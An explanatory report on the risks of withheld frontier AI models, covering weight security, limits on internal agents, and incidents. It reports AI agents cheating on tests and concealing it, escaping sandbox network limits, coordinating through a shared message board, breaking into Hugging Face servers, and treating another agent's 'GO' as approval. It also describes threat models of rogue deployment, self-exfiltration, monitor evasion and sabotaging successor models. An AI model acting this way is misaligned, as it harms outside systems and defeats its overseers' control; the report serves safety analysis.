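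Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Axios reported that by August, when Anthropic assessed Model 2, its most concrete task-based tests had stopped registering improvements. Low scores on these tests used to be good evidence that a model was not dangerous, but every leading model now scores highly, so a company needs harder tests or must rely more on its staff's judgement.

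Companies can also measure how much a model speeds up their own research. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for a model that has already accelerated AI development substantially. These measures are closer to what matters than an exam score, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether to allow internal use, because a company can observe the acceleration only after its staff have used the model. Before then, it has to rely on a forecast.

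A different problem with tests for misalignment is that a model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, or be misaligned only in situations that are hard to find.

Long tasks make such situations more likely. An agent that works for days may run into obstacles, gain access to new systems and lose track of its original instructions. An hour-long test might include none of these events. When many agents work together, one can pass a mistake to the others, or each can assume that another has checked the work. Testing each agent alone would miss these failures.

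Rare failures are hard to find even with realistic tests. If a model completes *n* independent test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the model could still fail as often as three times in 1,000. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 clean runs. If each run lasted a day, a 24-hour review would need 300,000 agents working at once. A 14-day review would need about 21,400, but few companies would devote even that much computing power to a single test.

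A passed test shows that particular testers, with particular tools and limited time, did not find a serious problem in one checkpoint. This result is useful, especially if the testers were likely to find any such problem. But it provides little evidence about the same model after more training, with wider permissions, or working alongside a thousand copies of itself.

A test result is most reassuring when it shows that a model is incapable of causing serious harm, even if its aims are bad. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. That argument weakens as models improve, and saturated tests make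 it harder to tell when it no longer holds.

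## Protecting withheld weights from theft

Safety tests show how a model behaves under its developer's controls, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. The model's tendency to refuse some requests offers little protection, because a modest amount of further training can remove it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, points out that anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have the less restricted Mythos 5, because the two models have identical weights.

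Theft of weights is also much harder to reverse than other unauthorised access. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using the model.

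### Why thieves might prefer an unreleased model

Acharya and Delaney call internal models a prime target because they may be well ahead of anything the public can use. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that some of the most dangerous versions of a model never leave the company. These include helpful-only versions, versions with extra training on subjects such as biology to measure the worst a model could do, and versions trained to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour. Because the company does not plan to release these versions, it may never test some of them for dangerous capabilities, and so may not know which files need the most protection.

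Restricting a model can make stealing its weights more attractive. Anthropic acknowledged in August that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get unfiltered answers without stealing the weights. A spy agency that could once have used false accounts now has more reason to try to steal them.

The extra value of an unreleased model falls as others catch up. Amodei, as quoted by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At that pace, a thief gains months of progress rather than years. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, there is little reason to steal the original. The blogger who commented on Anthropic's report thinks this has already happened to Mythos 5, because they consider the freely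 available GLM 5.3 just as capable. Even if they are right, this would not apply to a stronger internal model. The weights therefore need the most protection while the developer is ahead, which is also when its staff have the most reason to use them.

### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of the problem use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. These fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The first two are running unauthorised code and compromising login credentials. An attacker running code might exploit a known flaw that the company has not yet fixed, or a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers do not know about.

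The RAND team also divided attackers into five classes and estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class. The classes range from opportunistic criminals to state operations with huge resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. A system at SL3 can probably stop cybercrime gangs and insiders. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence agencies of major powers. At SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

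SL4 and SL5 therefore differ mostly in how badly a state wants the weights. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what AI safety will require, predicted that the weights of the first AI able to transform the economy would be among the most sought-after resources in history. It nevertheless proposed securing early versions of such AI against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, which is roughly SL4. A reader objected that states would surely make such a valuable target a top priority, so even SL5 might not be enough. The objection is persuasive for any model that gives its owner a large strategic lead.

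Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, calls for standards that developers can update and that reduce their productivity as little as possible.

A security level is hard to confirm because it describes whether an attack would fail. RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" proposes a benchmark set of protections for each level, and an assessor can check a company against that list. But a company could have nearly everything on the list and still lose its weights because of the one protection it lacks.

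### What developers have achieved

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 published safety policies covered the security of weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies are vague about the protections they would add for more dangerous models. OpenAI's framework, for example, contains little about the extra security a Critical model would get during development.

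In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had designed its security to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It excluded from this goal state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders covers anyone inside the company, however unskilled, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In August, the company added that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop the attackers it had excluded.

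*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's own account suggests that its security is more uneven. SL3 should stop insiders, but Anthropic does not claim to stop the ones closest to the weights. It does have at least one protection from the SL4 list, which is that employees' devices run only software the company has approved. The essay's estimate is a judgement about companies' plans and equipment, based on what they have disclosed, and not the result of an attempted break-in.

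Another critic doubts that Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. The disagreement is largely about whom to count as an insider. Anthropic has promised to stop corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, and an engineer who works for one of these competitors and has access to the machines could count as either.

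Attackers do use cloud providers to get into customers' systems. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals attacked an outside provider hosting research machines for Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. They used the provider to reach those machines and took datasets and other AI-related data. Neither this nor the April breach at Anthropic is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a competent spy would keep the theft secret.

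Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and because it thinks attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND's lower security levels depend on criminals being less skilled than states, and models that can write exploits are narrowing that gap, so a company that leaves its defences unchanged will stop fewer attackers each year.

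In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of improvements to the protection of its weights and training by 1 July 2027. It also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could fully automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic might then hold its most valuable weights so far for months before the improvements are finished. Its delay to the next training run gives the security staff some of those months to work on the improvements first.

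### The main defences and what they cost

The protections that slow a thief also tend to slow the staff, though companies have published almost no measurements of how much.

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access, only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights, and people with special privileges have to log in again every hour. These controls barely affect most employees, because they can do their work by sending the model questions. They mainly delay people who train models or study their inner workings. Some of those people are safety researchers, so very tight restrictions could slow research into whether the model is dangerous.

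Specialised hardware can protect the weights from the people who run the machines. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then read them. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. This would help protect the weights from cloud companies' staff. It is easiest to use with a finished model. During training, the weights change constantly across thousands of chips, and engineers often need to look inside when something goes wrong, so confidential computing would probably slow research more. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout research and development, but by April it had begun two other long-term security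 projects instead.

One of those projects concerned separated networks. Companies already divide their networks so that an intruder who gets into the email system, for example, cannot easily reach the training machines. A stronger version disconnects the most sensitive machines from the internet. Researchers then cannot download a software library when they need it or easily work from home, and agents lose access to the web. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and run typical work on them to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic gave no figures for the loss in its announcement. It also said the project had not focused on matching physical security, which an isolated network needs because a thief could still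 reach the machines in person.

None of this stops an employee who needs the weights for legitimate work but secretly plans to steal them. Companies can check people's backgrounds, divide sensitive work between teams and watch for unusual behaviour. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI systems search them for suspicious conduct by staff or models. Such monitoring takes little of researchers' time unless it raises many false alarms, but it may make the company a less pleasant place to work and discourage staff from raising concerns about their employer. Dividing up the work slows research more, because researchers who cannot see each other's results will repeat experiments and miss useful ideas. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what restrictions they could tolerate before designing the rules, because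 people tend to resist or work around security that makes their jobs miserable.

### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of weight files helps defenders, because a company can limit how much data leaves the network where it stores them.

A company can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data can leave each day. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could copy them out overnight, in about 4.4 hours. If the company allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, the same theft takes 200 days. The security team then has much longer to notice it, and by the end rivals may have built something as good. The limit would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out.

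A company can more easily set a low limit on outgoing data for a withheld model than for a public one. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so a company that sends customers a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes, twice the size of these weights. A thief could hide a lot of stolen data in that traffic. A model that answers only employees, inside the company's own network, needs far less outgoing capacity.

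The limit slows researchers down whenever they have to move something large. Copying a checkpoint to another data centre would take months at 10 gigabytes a day, so the company needs exempt routes for its own transfers, and a thief will look for those. The limit also has to cover the combined traffic through all exits, since an intruder with ten separate allowances would need only 20 days. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. An attacker who takes over the network's software might be able to raise the limit, but could not make a device send data faster than its hardware physically allows.

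A thief can also take something smaller. The table compares four possible targets, using round numbers for their sizes.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 200 days |
| The weights, stored at a quarter of the precision | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 50 days |
| 10,000 long transcripts of the model at work | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.4 hours |
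| 1,000 pages of notes on how to train the model | 5 megabytes | Under a second | 43 seconds |

Reducing the precision makes the model somewhat worse, but an intruder inside the network might accept that to save 150 days. The transcripts are useful for distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the copying model's dangerous abilities. A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing against distillation or the theft of notes. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since 2 terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone.

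### Theft of training methods

A developer's methods include its data preparation techniques, model designs and knowledge of which experiments failed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to these methods, with 44 kinds of attack and another five security levels. Unlike the weights, which are in one file, the methods are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation or read from a screen.

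This makes them harder to protect, though RAND does not consider the problem hopeless. The measures for the lower security levels are close to ordinary good practice, and many developers may already have them. Higher levels would presumably require a company to control who can learn what, which interferes with the open discussion that makes research teams productive. Even with perfect security, employees who move to a competitor would take their knowledge with them.

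A thief who steals a model's weights has one working model immediately. Using stolen training methods takes longer because the thief must first train a model, which requires time and computing power, but the methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The weights are therefore far more useful to a criminal gang. A state or rival company with its own data centres might prefer the methods, which it could use without possessing a file that would prove the theft. If a company locks away its best model but lets its researchers discuss how they built it, it is mainly protected against criminal gangs.

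### Storing a model and using it

A model that nobody uses should be much easier to protect. The developer can encrypt the weights, keep them on storage disconnected from every network, and split the key so that several people are needed to decrypt them. No data needs to leave, so the limit on outgoing data can be zero. The only research this slows is the work the model would have done.

When a whole company uses a model, decrypted copies of the weights are held in the memory of many machines, perhaps at several cloud providers. Engineers need access to keep those machines running. Even if ordinary employees can only send questions, an intruder can attack each connection between their computers and the model. Using the model can also improve security, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in the company's own defences.

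A middle option between these two arrangements is to apply the strictest rules to only a few models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies list all their internal models, identify any that are more dangerous than the best public model, and protect those against at least the standard operations of leading states. Most researchers could keep working as before with the less dangerous models, and the company would learn how to run a stricter system before extending it. The plan depends on the company classifying its models correctly, including minor versions that it might otherwise never test.

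Storing withheld weights does not fully protect them. The weights were on a large, connected training system before being stored, so a thief may already have a copy. Developers also often leave earlier checkpoints and backups on other machines, and the few trusted people who hold the key can still access the stored weights. If the developer then trains a stronger model, its weights will be in constant use across thousands of chips and will be a more attractive target for thieves.

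## Limiting what internal agents may do

An agent running on an unreleased model already works inside the network these defences protect, often with the same access as the employee who started it. Defences against theft do not restrict it, so the developer has to limit its autonomy separately.

### What an agent gets

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a slow program run faster. The agent needs to read the program's code, edit a copy and run tests, but it doesn't need access to the company's email, training data or model weights. A cautious developer would put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that holds only the copy, and give it a login that works only there and expires after a few hours. The developer would also limit the number of chips it can use and other agents it can start, block its internet access and stop it after a set time.

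The agent can run tests unattended, because a failed test harms nobody. But the company could require a person's approval before the agent merges its changes into shared code, starts a large job on the training machines or sends data out of the company. Having another model review these actions is quicker. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any step that needs extra permissions and either blocks it or asks the user.

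OpenAI and Anthropic both require a second person's approval before anyone can access model weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known rule of this kind. Under a two-person rule, an agent with one employee's login can't access the weights unless another person approves.

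### Why developers loosen the limits

An agent that waits for approval does less work. Suppose it takes one step every 30 seconds, one step in 20 needs approval, and a person takes ten minutes to respond. The agent works for ten minutes, then waits for ten, losing half its time. If only one step in 200 needs approval, it loses about 9%. But a request made just after the engineer goes home can still leave the agent idle all night.

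Approval also becomes less useful when requests are frequent, because people stop reading them carefully. Many staff at technology companies avoid the interruptions by using a mode in which the agent inherits all their permissions and never asks for approval. 80,000 Hours thinks AI companies may be more careful than other technology companies, but expects some of their agents to be able to do anything a research scientist there can.

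Developers also loosen limits during capability tests. To measure the most a model can do, they remove some safeguards and let agents run for much longer than customers can run them. The sandbox then has to contain a model that is working harder than usual under fewer safeguards.

### Three ways to cause harm from inside

To start a rogue deployment on the company's own computers without the staff's knowledge, agents need computing power, working credentials and access to a running copy of the model. They don't need to take the weights, because the company is already running them. Keeping the deployment going is harder, because the agents would have to stay unnoticed in usage logs, bills and network records, and be able to restart when staff shut a machine down.

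Self-exfiltration requires much more. The model has to reach its own weights, send a very large file past any limits on outgoing data, and find computers elsewhere with enough specialised chips to run it. Somebody has to pay for those computers, or the model has to break into them.

A model could also corrupt the successor it helps to train, perhaps using only the access its job provides. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets out eight pathways to catastrophe, which the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains individually. The four relevant here are putting less than full effort into safety research, sabotaging particular safety projects, planting flaws in code for later models to use, and poisoning the data that trains those models. The sabotage has to get past reviewers, survive further training and have the intended effect on a model that does not exist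 yet. A flawed model can also pass on a fault unintentionally if it produces some of its successor's training data.

The limits on an agent obstruct these harms to very different degrees.

| Limit | Rogue deployment | Self-exfiltration | Corrupting a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Keeps it small | Little effect once the copy runs elsewhere | Little effect |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Cut the agents off unless they obtain others | Keep the agent away from the weights | Help only if the agent's job does not involve training |
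| No access to the weights | Little effect, since the agents can use copies already running | Removes what the model needs most | Prevents direct changes to the weights, but not to data or code |
| No outside connections | Little effect inside the company | Blocks the way out | Little effect |
| Approval before merging code or data | Some help | Some help | The main barrier, if the reviewer can recognise sabotage |
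| Time limit | Ends the original run, but not others it has started | No effect after the copy has left | No effect after the change is in |

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

People could largely only argue about whether real agents could do any of this until METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March. It examined each company as a whole rather than one model, because an agent's permissions matter as much as its abilities.

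METR then asked whether internal agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on means from benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own experience. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress. In one benchmark, agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

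David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic role-playing a hostile model. He wrote 16 plans for subverting the company's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made none in any of four attempts.

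The motive METR found was to complete assigned tasks. Agents facing very hard tasks often cheated, and sometimes hid it. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. One agent that had to make a program faster disabled the timer instead. Such behaviour could lead to a rogue deployment because agents usually have a fixed amount of computing power, and more would help them finish. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to query an older model, GPT-3.5, through a particular account. The account had run out of credit, so Opus 4.6 searched the internet for a free model and used that.

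Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about the worst kind of misalignment, but an agent working only to finish its task may still take resources without permission.

The agents' opportunity to cause harm depended on the companies, which often gave them broad permissions. Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it had weaknesses that a capable model might exploit. However, the most advanced models could not solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which monitors could read. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a badly misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most, because serious sabotage takes many separate actions. Staff could then undo most of the damage.

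METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

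The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but they had considerable influence in other ways. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information, and METR noted this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying where.

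METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but these choices make the report more useful for understanding the industry as a whole than for finding out which company is most careful.

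### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents provided a much larger example than any in METR's report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model the company never intended to release. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI was running both on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws.

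The trouble had begun in training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break out of its restrictions and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in a shared internal system, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and by late May agents were using the system as a message board to help one another reach the internet.

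OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. One internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity caused the shared system to fail. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The people leading the response had not understood how important the message board was, and on 8 July the agents built another.

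Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert flagged the suspicious activity. On 20 July, OpenAI linked that activity to the intrusion, and it announced the link the next day.

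METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

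The agents were trying to do well on the test, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They read a published paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject an answer unless they appeared to have found it properly. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents found their answers, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

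The problem was worse on hard tasks and long runs. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if they could reason for longer. One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget.

Some agents refused to take part, and one objected to emailing a real person under false pretences. Another paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Then a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused took this as permission. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

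The incident is an imperfect example of a rogue deployment because OpenAI's staff had started these test runs. But the staff neither knew about nor permitted most of what the agents did. The agents also worked together far more effectively than the "small" deployments METR had considered plausible a few months earlier. Their stealth had not improved to the same extent. They caused an outage, left a long written record and, according to Greenblatt, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

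According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of the full report, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how well its safeguards and planned repairs work, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

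### What the incident shows about unreleased models

OpenAI's customers were using models with more safeguards than the ones inside the company. OpenAI's internal tests left out the instructions and surrounding software that come with its public products. When the company later gave these to a model, the model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests involved.

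OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can establish that the alert is a false alarm.

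An unreleased model may also be worse behaved because its developer is still experimenting with how to train it. During one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Such probing became more common, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication. Loose limits during training thus helped produce a model more inclined to break limits later, a form of corruption that did not require any model to plan it.

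Other developers have had milder incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found three cases in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and was in transcripts that Anthropic had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The January breach went unnoticed for seven months, so the lack of a known incident at a company is weak evidence that none has happened.

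The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test, though this time the testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 continued to believe it was in a simulation even after meeting evidence that it was not.

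Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It has since cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Chris Painter, METR's president, discussed the OpenAI incident alongside patterns across the industry when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

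The incident at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes this to the agents' limited capabilities. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His timing is a guess and he runs a competing company, but he asks every frontier developer, including his own, to act as if the incident had happened to them.

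### Anthropic's rating and METR's review

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low. It also admitted to errors in its own processes that it did not think were dangerous at that level of capability, but that showed a standard of rigour too low for more capable models. In August, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

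The rating is based on roughly how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it could cause and whether Anthropic would stop that harm in time. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but judges that they do so to complete their tasks and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It considers a hidden, severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour very unlikely. It claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the worst outcomes if it is wrong about that.

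Much of this relies on the claim that the models are bad at covert action. Finding no serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none if a model could not hide it, but much weaker evidence if it could. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the report's most important claim and describes many of the arguments as hand-wavy. Anthropic became less confident in one of these arguments after the Hugging Face incident.

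The argument also assumes that a misaligned model would have to try many times. Suppose monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^*n* after *n* attempts, or about 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Relying on repeated attempts works well against slow sabotage that staff can reverse, but badly against self-exfiltration, where one success may be enough. It also works badly against a model that has found a blind spot, because the monitor will then miss every attempt for the same reason.

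Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. They tentatively agreed with the rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but thought this part of the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

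### Limits that do not rely on the model's good behaviour

The most dependable limits on a misaligned model are those that work without its cooperation. For example, an agent cannot copy weights it cannot reach or use a credential that has expired. These limits hold as long as the agent cannot change them and the software enforcing them works. OpenAI's agents got past a block on their internet access in July, so the company's new network barriers around high-risk work have two independent layers.

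Caps on time and computing power also help, but they have to apply to agents as a group. In July, agents left notes that others could use and shared the results of separate runs, so a strict budget for each agent would not have limited what they could do together. A developer also needs to clear shared storage between runs and count the total computing power all the agents use.

Relying on instructions, or on training a model to behave well, requires much stronger assumptions. OpenAI's public instructions and software produced an impressive hundredfold improvement, but in models that misbehaved to get a better score. A model with lasting aims of its own might follow the same instructions only until it had a good opportunity to ignore them. Its refusals are no safer to rely on, because they depend on the same training.

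Human approval falls between these. It still works against a misaligned model if the reviewer examines the action itself, such as a request to open a new network connection. It is much weaker if the reviewer relies on the agent's explanation or has to judge thousands of lines of code. The approval also has to come through a channel that agents cannot write to, or another agent's "GO" may pass as approval.

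Monitoring works only if the model reveals its intentions in its reasoning or actions and the monitor reports them. Companies generally use their own models as monitors, so a misaligned model's monitor might be a close copy of it. Companies can test a monitor by planting examples of bad behaviour and checking whether it flags them, but a monitor that can tell which examples are planted could flag those and still ignore real bad behaviour.

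All these limits are weakest at preventing a model from corrupting its successor. Network controls and locked weights do not stop an agent from writing subtly bad training data when producing training data is its job. A developer can have people and unrelated models check the work, and can record which model produced what so that it can remove a model's contributions later. The surest protection is to keep an untrusted model away from its successor's data, code and safety tests, but the developer then loses much of the research speed it was using the model to gain.

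## How much withheld models speed up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published estimates of how much work AI does in their own research, and METR spent eleven weeks studying the question inside Anthropic. The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. A model writes code for its developer's researchers, runs their experiments and suggests new ones. The next model therefore arrives sooner and, being more capable, can do more of the work on the one after that. In the fullest version, a model would design and train its successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point.

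Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build a model, and each new model lets it work 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. The next three models take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months, so the developer builds four in 29 months instead of 48. But improvements also become harder to find, and if each model needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, every model still takes 12 months. AI research speeds up only if the developer's speed grows faster than the amount of work each new model needs.

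A company that withholds a model from the public but lets its researchers use it removes the dangers of public use, but the model can still help them build stronger ones. Withholding could speed up this research for a while, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead. But the company also loses the revenue that would have bought more chips, so this advantage may not last.

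Models can also improve the hardware. According to Liberty (2026) in *Living One Model Ahead*, OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip. On selected operations, AI-written programs for the chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

### An advantage that rivals cannot see

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in September that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. This is weak evidence about how much Astra sped up research, because Sottiaux was describing products that OpenAI would ship early, picked out only some of its plans, and was promoting a model that had just gone on sale.

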